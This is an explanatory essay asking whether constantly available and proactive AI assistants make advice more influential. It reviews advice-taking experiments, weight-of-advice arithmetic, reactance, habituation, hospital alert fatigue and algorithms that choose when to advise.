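# Does Advice Become More Influential When the Advisor Is Always Available?

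## What "influential" and "always available" mean

Advice is an opinion, a recommendation or a piece of information that one party offers to another who has a decision to make and keeps the final say. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades, mostly to learn what makes people follow it, such as the advisor's apparent expertise, the difficulty of the problem and the listener's own knowledge. They have seldom studied how much of the time the advisor is available, because a human advisor can hardly be available all the time. A doctor or an older sister has other things to do and couldn't take forty questions a day for long.

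An AI assistant on a phone has no such limit. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Some of the newest assistants also act without being asked. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse, send email and make purchases this way, and became available in December to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta released a rival agent, Muse, in September, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

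Such products are proactive assistants, AI systems that act or speak without waiting for a request. Whether their constant presence makes their advice more influential depends on how "always available" and "influential" are defined, since each can mean several things.

### Cheap asking, unasked messages and constant watching

In the plainest sense, an advisor is "always available" if a person can consult it at any moment with almost no effort, even if it never starts a conversation. An ordinary chatbot fits this description.

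Even a little extra effort seems to make people much less likely to get advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants on a university course played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. One recommendation was always on the screen. To see another, from a "personal AI" whose answers the researchers had scripted, players had to type a code before a timer ran out. They obtained this advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, 43.5% when it had six, 39.9% when it had eight and 24.6% when it had ten.

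Part of that drop reflects typing errors rather than lost interest, since the share of rounds in which players at least tried fell only from 53.6% to 42.4%. Everyone also met the codes in the same order, with different forecasting tasks along the way, so fatigue or the tasks themselves may explain some of it. The differences between people are harder to attribute to the design. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the personal AI's advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code, while three obtained it every time. Even when advice takes little effort to get, many people don't consult it. The same holds outside the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about 25% of people who had created a Muse now used it daily, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

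Giving unsolicited advice is different from being always available. A clinic can text its patients every morning to take a walk without being an advisor they can consult. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Early usage figures may reflect this. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, but more than 4 million used it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The figures don't show what the other million or so were doing, but they may have been reading things that Muse had sent them.

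"Always available" can also mean that the advisor observes continuously. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the user approves. Both require the software to keep checking bills and purchases. Continuous observation doesn't have to mean frequent contact, though. A bank's fraud system, for example, examines every payment but may contact the customer once a year.

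An advisor that observes a person could have more influence on them even if its advice stayed the same, because people may defer to an advisor that seems to know things about them. Liu and Sinchaisri model this mathematically. In their model, a person averages three numbers (their own prior guess, an outside advisor's recommendation and a personal AI's recommendation), weighting each in proportion to how precise they believe it to be. If they trust all three equally, each gets a third of the weight. The weights change if the person believes that the right answer depends partly on private facts about them, which the AI can see and the outside advisor cannot. With the model's setting for private information halfway up its range, the AI's weight rises from 33% to about 45% and the outside advisor's falls from 33% to about 18%. This result follows from assumptions about how people reason, not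 from observations of them, but it shows why being observed by an advisor is separate from being able to ask it for advice.

The three also carry different risks for the advisor. Reactance (the urge to resist a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose) and habituation (a weakening response to a repeated signal) are much greater risks when the advisor speaks first than when it waits to be asked. A trial of daily text messages is therefore poor evidence about a chatbot that only answers, and vice versa.

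### Advice about facts and advice about how to live

Normative guidance is advice about what a person ought to do or value, such as "You should work less and see your parents more." Factual advice gives information, such as "Your internet bill went up by $15." Everyday advice often mixes the two. A list of apartments within the user's budget is mostly factual, but a suggestion to take the smallest one and save the difference depends on a view about what money is for.

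The distinction matters because people can check factual advice. They can see whether the bill rose, and they will stop trusting an assistant that keeps getting bills wrong. But they can't look up whether they ought to see their parents more, so a bad advisor on such questions may go uncorrected for much longer.

It is less clear that people yield more easily on normative questions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. When participants knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer, and 55% of the way on subjective or uncertain ones. The higher figure may not apply to normative questions, because the "subjective or uncertain" questions were things like sales forecasts and ratings of physicians. A person may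 have firmer views on whether to forgive someone.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a charitable donation after chatting with a language model, after chatting with a human advisor, or with no advice. They rated the language models as significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Evidently an advisor can seem convincing without changing what people decide, so asking users how much an assistant influences them is a weak test. A better test compares what a person would have decided without the advice with what they decided after hearing it.

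### Measuring the pull of one piece of advice

The judge-advisor experiment makes that comparison. One participant, the "judge", gets a question with a numerical answer. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a version with easy-to-follow steps.

Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each question, they gave a best estimate and a range they thought 95% likely to contain the true date. They then answered the same questions again, but this time the screen showed the student's earlier answer, for instance 1905, next to the answer of an "advisor K", for instance 1830. The student then gave a final estimate. The advisors were students from an earlier study, and the computer picked their answers at random from a pool of 50. Each final estimate with a smaller-than-average error earned a bonus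 of one shekel, about 30 cents, so the students had some reason to use the advice well.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first says 100, hears 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. The formula works in both directions. A student who went from 1905 to 1890 after seeing 1830 moved 15 of 75 years, a weight of 0.2. (The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have landed on the right year.)

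Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight, on average, than their own opinion. The more knowledgeable half gave it 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the advisor's reasons, so they give their own opinion more weight. The average was higher, 0.39, across the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled. It varied mainly with how the advisor was described, from 0.32 for advisors who sounded unreliable to 0.48 for those who sounded expert.

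The measure has gaps when used to judge an advisor who is always available. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero. An assistant that irritated its user into doing the opposite would therefore get the same score as one the user ignored. The average can also hide differences between individuals. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, examined more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and distinguished between people who declined the advice, adopted it fully or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined. A mean weight of 0.3 might describe ten people who each moved three tenths of the way toward the advice, or three who adopted it fully and seven who did not move.

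That difference matters in practice because many real decisions, such as whether to take a job, don't allow a compromise between the options. For these decisions, researchers can instead measure advice acceptance, which is the share of cases in which a person switches to the option the advisor recommended.

The largest gap in this research is how people decide whether to ask for advice. In nearly all of these experiments, judges receive advice without asking for it. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the meta-analysis looked at advice that judges could choose whether to receive, and Hütter and Ache (2016) likewise observe in *Seeking advice* that research has concentrated on how people use advice once they have it. Easy access mostly affects the earlier decision to ask, so these experiments provide a lot of evidence about the influence of advice but rather little about the effect of availability.

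### One question, two answers

Suppose a woman consults an occasional advisor, perhaps a former teacher, on two decisions a month, and gives the advice a weight of 0.5 each time. Suppose a man consults an assistant on his phone about forty decisions a month and gives it a weight of only 0.2. Adding up the weights gives a rough figure for total influence, the combined effect of an advisor on all of a person's decisions over a period:

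occasional advisor: 2 × 0.5 = 1

constant advisor: 40 × 0.2 = 8

The constant advisor has less than half the influence of the occasional one per consultation, but eight times as much over the month. Two researchers who agree on all the numbers could therefore disagree about whether constant availability makes advice more influential, if one measures influence per consultation and the other measures it over the month.

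The figures are invented, but they show how far the weight would have to fall before the phone assistant's total no longer exceeded the teacher's. At forty consultations a month, the totals would be equal at a weight of 0.025, when the user would be almost ignoring the assistant. The arithmetic doesn't require the weight to fall at all. Experiments are needed to find out whether people discount an advisor more as it speaks more. The possibility that they do is the main reason to consider selective advising, in which the advisor speaks on some decisions and stays silent on others.

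In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players gave the personal AI's advice an average weight of 0.41 when it appeared without a code. If that weight also held for players who had to type a code, the AI's average influence per round would be 0.507 × 0.41, or about 0.21, with the shortest code, and 0.246 × 0.41, or about 0.10, with the longest. The longest code would roughly halve the advice's influence because fewer players would see it, even though it would be just as persuasive to those who did. The assumption of equal weight may well be wrong, since people who make the effort to get advice may also be more willing to follow it.

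Simple addition ignores how much each decision matters. Suppose the former teacher's two decisions were whether to marry and whether to emigrate, while the assistant's forty were about lunch and bus routes. Totals of 8 for the assistant and 1 for the teacher would then be a poor way to rank them. Weighting each decision by its importance fixes this in principle, and the teacher ranks higher once the teacher's decisions count for more than eight times as much as the assistant's. But there is no agreed scale for setting the weights.

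Adding up the effects of individual suggestions also ignores their direction. Forty small suggestions in different directions may leave a person's month about the same as it would have been, but forty in the same direction will change it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This gives the company an interest in suggestions that end in a purchase. Each suggestion might involve a trivial sum and carry a low weight, but the total could still be large.

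## Why constant availability could raise influence or lower it

How often people consult an advisor and how much weight they give the advice may well be linked, although the comparison between the former teacher and the phone assistant treated them as separate. Some theories imply that constant availability makes an advisor more influential, and others imply that people tire of it. Most of these theories are decades older than chatbots and come from research on advertising, historical trivia or simple reflexes.

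### Cheaper questions

The simplest reason to expect more influence is that people ask for advice more often when asking is easier. Suppose a person asks whenever the expected gain from advice exceeds the burden of asking, including time, effort and money. The person faces three decisions, with expected gains from advice of 50, 5 and 1. If the burden of asking is 20, perhaps because it requires an appointment, the person asks only about the first decision. If the burden is 0.5, the person asks about all three.

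Consultations have tripled, but the added ones are less important, so the total gain from advice has risen only 12%, from 50 to 56.

The average weight of advice may also fall even if nobody has grown tired of the advisor. Yaniv's less knowledgeable students gave advice more weight than the more knowledgeable ones did, and people presumably expect to gain most from advice when they know little. As asking gets easier, they start asking about things they already feel fairly sure of, where advice changes their answers less. A fall in the average weight after a chatbot becomes available is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless the questions stay the same.

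In the model, every question is equally hard to ask, but this is often false with human advisors. Questions about debt, drinking or a failing marriage can be embarrassing, and the advisor may resent them. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that prospective advisors felt more pressured by indirect requests for help when they thought the person could have avoided the problem, and that they then gave worse advice. Suppose the question worth 50 has a difficulty, on the same scale, of 60 with a sister and 0.5 with a phone. The person would ask only the phone, so constant availability would add the most important question of the week.

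People must also know roughly what they would gain by asking for advice. Someone who doesn't suspect a mistake expects no gain and never asks, however easy asking becomes, so only unsolicited advice can reach that person.

### Free advice

People may also value advice less when it is free. In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) repeated Yaniv's procedure with 73 students, using questions about dates in American history, but let them choose whether to see the advice. The advice was free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4 for another. Gino told the students that the advice came from randomly chosen participants in an earlier study, so the price did not indicate its quality.

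In one experiment, 95% of people took the free advice and 56% bought the paid advice. The average weight was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid. Buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, which suggests that they weren't just readier to listen to advice in general. In a second experiment, 88 people received both kinds whether they wanted them or not, and the weights were 0.42 for free advice and 0.62 for paid. Gino attributes the difference to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people use something because they have already spent money on it.

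Multiplying the share of people who took the advice by the weight they gave it yields about 0.44 for free advice (0.95 × 0.46) and 0.40 for paid advice (0.56 × 0.72). People gave free advice over a third less weight than paid advice, but enough more of them took it that its total influence was slightly higher.

These results need some caution because journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers over problems with their data. Many Co-Authors' page *Living #136*, where Gino could explain where this paper's data came from, has no statement. Gino does cite two earlier studies, by other researchers, in which paying for advice beforehand made people use it more. The advisors in both were experts, though, so the payment may have made the advice look better.

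Even if the effect is real, it may not make a commercial assistant less influential. Gino's students paid one fee for 15 answers, much as a subscriber pays one fee for a month. Someone who spends $20 a month on OpenAI's Dots has a sunk cost to justify and pays nothing extra for the next question, which could lead them to ask more questions and give the answers more weight. Gino also varied the price of advice but not its quantity, so the results don't show whether people value advice less because it is plentiful.

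### Familiarity and repetition

An advisor who is always available becomes familiar, and people tend to believe what is familiar. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A statement seems truer the second time a person encounters it, even without new evidence. Most experiments on the effect used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used many more and found that trivia statements kept gaining credibility, but by a smaller amount each time.

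Some of that credibility passes to the speaker. In *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), 90 participants read statements from 40 individuals, half of them repeated, and judged the people behind the repeated statements more credible. In a further experiment, participants were more willing to believe new statements from those people. An assistant could plausibly gain trust in the same way, by telling its user many small things that sound familiar. But these findings about trivia may not extend to advice on how to live, where the user may already hold a firm opinion.

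Repetition affects arguments differently from trivia. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, played people a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row and asked how much they agreed with it. Agreement rose and then fell as the number of repetitions increased. Liking for images often follows a similar pattern with repeated exposure.

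The number of arguments people remembered had almost no relation to how much their attitudes changed, so the rise did not come from learning the message better. Attitude change was more closely related to people's thoughts. Objections became rarer at first and then more common, while neutral thoughts increased throughout. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions give listeners time to appreciate the arguments, but after that they start looking for faults out of boredom or reactance.

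Other psychologists found that repetition made people think less carefully about a message, which seems to contradict this. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) found that the effect depended on whether the topic mattered to people personally. When it did, repetition widened the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, which suggests closer scrutiny. When it didn't, repetition narrowed the gap. Users may therefore eventually see through a bad advisor on the questions they care about. But when asking is easy, the extra questions they ask are mostly ones they don't care much about, and on those a weak argument may get easier to accept each time they hear it.

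The curve from a single laboratory session may not describe months of contact. Koch (2017) complains in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication* that researchers usually show a persuasive message once and assume that further exposures would work similarly. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024), an experiment that followed people over time, found no curve. The messages made people think more and resist more, but didn't change their attitudes. These reactions stayed about level from one exposure to the next, except for anger, which rose steadily.

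### Effects that build up and fade

Repetition has another possible advantage, which is that it can top up an effect before it disappears. Suppose each message adds 1 unit of influence and 90% of whatever influence exists survives to the next day:

influence today = 0.9 × influence yesterday + 1

A daily message brings the total effect to 1 on the first day, 1.9 on the second and about 8.9 after three weeks. The total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. With a message every ten days, the total peaks at about 1.5, falls to 0.6 before the next message and averages 1. Daily advice therefore has the greater total effect unless each daily message has less than a tenth of the effect of an occasional one.

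The rate of fading does not affect that comparison. If only half the influence survived each day, the influence of a daily message would settle at 2 and that of a message every ten days would average 0.2. The ratio would still be ten, because the daily advisor sends ten times as many messages. Fading does mean that an advisor must keep sending messages to maintain its influence. At 90% survival, a daily advisor that stops loses half its accumulated influence in about a week.

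The model sets no upper limit on influence, although nobody can be more than fully persuaded. In a more realistic version, each message would move the person 30% of the remaining distance towards the advice, and a tenth of the accumulated movement would fade each day. Daily messages would then keep the person about 81% of the way to full persuasion, compared with an average of 26% for messages every ten days. The daily advisor's lead would shrink from tenfold to threefold, but each daily message would still have to become about 89% weaker before the daily advisor had less influence than the occasional one.

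A more damaging omission from the original model is that people can leave. This means daily advice can have less influence over a year than occasional advice, even if each message is equally persuasive. In the model, each message contributes a total of 10 units of influence, spread over the days it takes to fade. If daily messages annoy a user into muting them after 30 days, they contribute 300 units over the year, an average of 0.8 a day. The advisor that wrote every ten days and was never muted averages 1 a day.

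Both versions also assume that all the messages push in one direction on one matter, as thirty reminders to exercise would.

### Resistance, boredom and overload

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, starts from people's belief that they are free to act in some way. Anything that makes this freedom harder to use threatens it, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* counts attempts at persuasion among such threats. Reactance then drives people to restore the freedom, according to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*. If a man regards his Sundays as his own and an assistant sends him the message "You should call your mother today", he may restore his freedom by not calling, or by deciding that the assistant is stupid.

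*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which pooled 33 studies, found that language threatening people's freedom increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20, and that angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23). Both effects are modest, and they come from comparing forceful language with gentler language, so they provide little evidence about how often messages are sent. In principle, a hundred polite suggestions could provoke less reactance than one order. Frequency may still matter, because *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination* identifies fatigue from long exposure to similar messages as a second source of reactance.

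Habituation doesn't require a sense of threat. Thompson and Spencer (1966) gave the classic list of its nine features, and *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) changed only a few and added one. Responses to a repeated stimulus decline steeply at first and then more slowly. They decline faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and recover when it stops for a while. A different, usually strong, stimulus can restore the response at once. The decline also spreads to similar stimuli, so a user who has learned to ignore an assistant's shopping tips may also ignore its health warnings.

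People might also stop listening because of cognitive burden, the mental effort of weighing each recommendation against their own judgment. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) expect this burden to be greatest for people who consider themselves experts.

The reminders that doctors and nurses get from electronic health records offer a way to tell overload from habituation. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than 1.2 million reminders, on subjects such as vaccines and screening, that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about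 the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not show the decline over time that habituation would imply. An earlier study cited in the paper did find such a decline. The response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders that arrive alone. With two per visit, the rate falls to 28%, for an average of 0.56 acceptances per visit. Three reminders yield 0.59, four yield 0.55, and six yield 0.40, the same as one. This calculation assumes that a difference between clinicians reflects the effect of adding reminders, which may not be true. Still, the median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, close to the point where another would start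 to reduce the total.

### Where the accounts disagree

A period of silence is a good way to test these explanations. If influence builds up and fades, a person's opinions should drift back once the advisor stops talking. If people habituate to advice, they should respond more strongly to the next message after a silence. Both can happen in the same week, so a researcher has to measure the person's standing opinion separately from their reaction to new advice. If the problem is cognitive burden, people should become more likely to accept advice as soon as they have less of it to weigh at once, even without a long rest.

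Reactance should be strongest when advice is unsolicited and weak when people asked for it, whereas burden can build up in either case. Replacing "you must" with "you could" should reduce reactance, and almost any change in the signal, even a new sound, should reduce habituation. Burden should ease only if the advice becomes easier to judge or there is less of it.

If sunk costs matter, paying users should give the same advice more weight than free users do from the first day, before boredom could have an effect. If people merely ask less important questions when it is easy to ask, the average weight they give advice should fall, while the weight they give it on any particular question should stay the same.

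The predictions differ most when an assistant that has spent a year recommending restaurants gives its first serious warning. The user should take it more seriously than a warning from a new assistant if familiarity builds trust in the source, but less seriously if habituation spreads from one kind of message to another.

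## Advice on every decision compared with advice on some

Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on cognitive burden is the most direct test of whether constant advice wears people out. One group of participants got an AI's advice on all eight of their decisions, and the other got it on six. Nobody could ask for advice or turn it down, so the results apply more to an assistant that comments on everything its user does than to a chatbot that waits for a question.

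### Eight decisions about money

The 455 participants each worked through eight financial scenarios with several options. In one, they had $5,000 to invest for three to five years and wanted to avoid extreme swings. Two options were sensible (a low-fee stock index fund, or a mix of stocks and bonds with a little cryptocurrency), and others, such as putting everything into one technology company, were clearly worse. Because each scenario had two good answers, the AI could disagree with someone who had already chosen well and still give sound advice. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message, and then kept or changed their choice, without ever learning whether they had been right.

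The first two tasks worked the same way for everyone. On two of the next four, picked at random, the selective AI displayed "No advice available", while the constant AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. On the last two tasks, both groups received a recommendation to switch to a good option, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

The researchers classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. These self-rated experts accepted 38.2% of the final recommendations (42 of 110) with constant advice and 53.3% (64 of 120) with selective advice. The other 340 participants accepted more with constant advice (73.4%) than with selective advice (68.1%). The two groups differed significantly in how they responded to the type of advice, but the difference among non-experts was not statistically significant by itself.

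Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both conditions. The researchers recruited extra people with very low or very high expertise, so this average doesn't describe the public. But it shows how a company that tested selective advising on all its users at once could wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

People's beliefs about their skill mattered more than their actual skill. On the first two tasks, the self-rated experts' initial answers were right about 79% of the time, compared with 74% for everyone else. People who answered well did not respond to selective advice differently from people who answered badly.

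Experts who received constant advice seem to have become less receptive to it over time. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted 56.7% of the AI's corrections before the two conditions diverged and 41.4% afterwards. With selective advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later gap of about 26 percentage points is significant (p = 0.013), but the decline under constant advice is only marginally significant (p = 0.082), and the whole comparison is based on 182 answers. If the decline is real, the main effect of withholding some advice was to prevent it, since acceptance with selective advice rose only a little.

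Acceptance rates alone don't measure total influence, because the selective AI gave less advice. Suppose that every piece of advice called for a change and that people accepted it at the final rates throughout. A self-rated expert would then change 3.1 of the eight decisions with constant advice (8 × 0.382) and 3.2 with selective advice (6 × 0.533). Other people would change 5.9 and 4.1. By staying silent on a quarter of the decisions, the AI would lose about 30% of its influence on other people but none on experts.

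Some participants also missed a correct answer because the AI gave no advice on tasks where its advice would have been sound. Over the four tasks that included the silences, 83% of final answers were right with selective advice and 91% with constant advice, although the first answers had been about equally good. On the last two tasks, experts in the selective group got 87% of their final answers right, against 78% for experts in the constant group. Part of that lead was already present in their first answers (71% against 65%). After adjusting for this, Wolczynski and colleagues still found that selective advice improved experts' final answers relative to everyone else's.

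### How much burden explains

At the end of the session, participants rated their agreement with three statements about burden, such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding", from 1 to 5. Self-rated experts averaged 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. Non-experts averaged 2.81 with both types of advice.

To estimate how much this relief contributed to acceptance, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which combines how far selective advice lowered burden with how much more often people with a lower burden accepted advice. For experts, the estimate was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). The full difference in experts' acceptance was 15.1 points, so lower burden accounts for only about 15% of it.

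In their abstract, Wolczynski and colleagues make the larger claim that burden accounts for the difference between experts and non-experts. They do find almost no remaining effect of selective advice after adjusting for burden. But they estimate that effect for experts and non-experts together, and the two groups' opposite responses would roughly cancel out whether or not burden mattered. Participants also rated their burden after accepting or rejecting the advice, so some may have called the advice demanding because they had rejected it.

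The researchers tested reactance as a rival explanation. In the first six tasks, the constant AI disagreed with its users about three times on average and the selective AI about once, and the extra disagreement might have irritated the experts. But experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final advice, and the decline was steeper among those who had met less (18.5 points, against 10.9). This is weak evidence against reactance, because the researchers counted disagreements and didn't ask people whether they felt pushed around. With only 55 experts in the constant group, they could also have missed a sizeable effect.

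They also tested whether advice seemed more valuable when it was rarer. If it did, experts in the selective group should have been more confident in it, but they rated their confidence in the final recommendations at 76 out of 100, compared with 78 in the constant group. Experts might still have given rarer advice closer attention, which a question about confidence wouldn't measure.

The instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation. They told the selective group that the AI would offer advice only when it was "highly valuable", but a random draw decided when advice appeared. Experts in the two groups accepted advice about equally often before the first decision without it, so the description probably didn't produce the effect by itself. It may have contributed by giving people a good reason for the missing advice. People might respond less favorably to an assistant that sometimes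 withheld advice without explanation.

The conditions also differed in more than how often the AI gave advice. When the selective AI withheld advice, the constant AI recommended a change, sometimes from one good option to another, so the experts may have tired of being second-guessed rather than of advice in general. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and the "experts" were people who considered themselves good with money, whatever their profession. The effect was larger under stricter definitions of expertise but was no longer significant under looser ones.

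### Programs that choose when to advise

Withholding advice at random in that experiment ensured that better advice couldn't explain the results. A practical system would instead try to withhold the advice that helps least. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built such a system for a task in which people read short descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested again.

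The researchers had 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment and knew what each defendant had gone on to do. They marked the cases where a risk-assessment algorithm had been more accurate than the person. Then they trained a second program to recognize such cases from the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate. When a new participant made an estimate, the second program determined whether they were shown the algorithm's estimate.

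Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online participants, who judged 50 defendants each. Some got no advice, some got it every time, some got it at random, and some got it only when the trained program triggered it. A final group got it only when the algorithm was closer to the truth than the participant, which the researchers could arrange because they knew the outcomes. The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

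| When participants got advice | Share of estimates with advice | Acceptance | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | 0.719 |
| At random | 25% | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| Always | 100% | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| When the trained program chose | 37% | 73.5% | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm was closer | 39% | 72.3% | 0.825 |

People accepted advice given at random times more than twice as often as constant advice, but their estimates were slightly worse because they often had no advice when they needed it. With the trained program, both acceptance and accuracy were higher than with constant advice. Participants wrongly classed 23% of law-abiding defendants as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke their release terms, compared with 42%.

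Noti and Chen call the jump in acceptance a "scarcity effect". They looked for it within the random group, where some people got more advice than others by chance, and found that those who got less advice accepted a larger share of it (a correlation of −0.23). These participants knew the timing was random, so they had no reason to think advice was reserved for important cases.

How much advice participants got depended on their own estimates as well as on chance, because the program also withheld advice whenever an estimate matched the algorithm's. People whose estimates were already close to the algorithm's therefore got less advice, and they may have found it easier to accept. Occasional and constant advice were also presented differently. People who got occasional advice were asked to accept it or edit their estimate, while people who got constant advice saw the algorithm's figure and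 could revise their own. Noti and Chen acknowledge that this difference might explain part of the gap between 30.5% and 68.3%.

The trained program had nearly as much total influence as the constant advisor while interrupting people about a third as often. Out of every 100 estimates, participants adopted the algorithm's figure about 27 times when the trained program chose when to give advice (37 × 0.735), about 17 times when the timing was random, and at most 30 times when advice was constant.

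But constant advice also affected people's first estimates, which acceptance doesn't measure. Participants who saw the algorithm's figure every time began to imitate it before they had seen its advice on the new case. The algorithm never put anyone's risk at zero. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of their first estimates and people with the trained program in 11%, but people with constant advice chose it in only 2.2%. The drop was a loss, because estimates of zero had been more accurate than people's estimates in general.

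The weight of advice measures movement from the first judgment, so it misses any influence the advisor may already have had on that judgment. A user who seems to be ignoring a constant advisor may have made a first judgment that was already close to the advice.

Noti and Chen's program considers only whether the algorithm is likely to be closer to the truth. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also take into account whether the person would listen and how much effort it would take to weigh the advice. Their program offers advice that contradicts the person only if:

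chance of acceptance × expected improvement > cost of weighing the advice

Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1 and reconsidering a diagnosis as a loss of 0.1. An AI's diagnosis differs from a doctor's on whether a patient has heart disease, and the AI's is 80% likely to be right. Switching to the AI's answer would cut the expected loss by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2. If the doctor accepts such advice half the time, the expected gain is 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 lost by reconsidering, so the AI gives the advice. If the doctor accepts it one time in twenty, the expected gain is only 0.03, so the AI withholds the advice even though its diagnosis is probably right.

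The researchers tried this on simulated experts. One was a doctor who diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about everyone. The program gave 65% of its advice on women, although most of the patients were men. In those cases, the doctor accepted its advice nearly twice as often as advice from a conventional program, which advised on every patient. When the researchers counted the doctor's effort against the benefits, the conventional program did more harm than good.

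In these simulations, whether the doctor accepts advice depends on how confident the doctor and the AI are, and how rarely the AI gives advice has no effect. The gains in *The Value of AI Advice* therefore come entirely from better selection of which decisions to advise on. The size of those gains with real doctors is unknown.

Both systems also have to learn from past cases with known right answers. No such cases exist for questions like whether someone should see their parents more, so neither system could learn when to offer that kind of advice.

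### Fewer alerts in hospitals

Doctors and nurses call the problem alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to warnings because there are so many. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept electronic reminders as the number per visit rose. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder about the same patient that year.

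After dismissing a reminder, clinicians dismissed its repeats 88% of the time. For warnings about drug interactions and allergies, they dismissed repeats 99.9% of the time. Many of these dismissals could have been sensible, since a repeat may carry no new information.

More messages didn't always reduce acceptance. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the other reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complicated conditions. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

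Removing almost any alert should make the remaining ones more effective if scarcity matters, but if selection matters, the benefit depends on which alerts are removed. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024, tested a system that warned doctors only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* (drug-drug interactions) reports that the use of these combinations fell by 12%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that doctors also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

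The researchers published one list of combinations that deserve an alert and another of combinations that don't, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The trial therefore changed which alerts doctors saw as well as how many. Four of the nine units had no such alerts beforehand, so the new system increased interruptions there, and scarcity can't explain all of the 12%.

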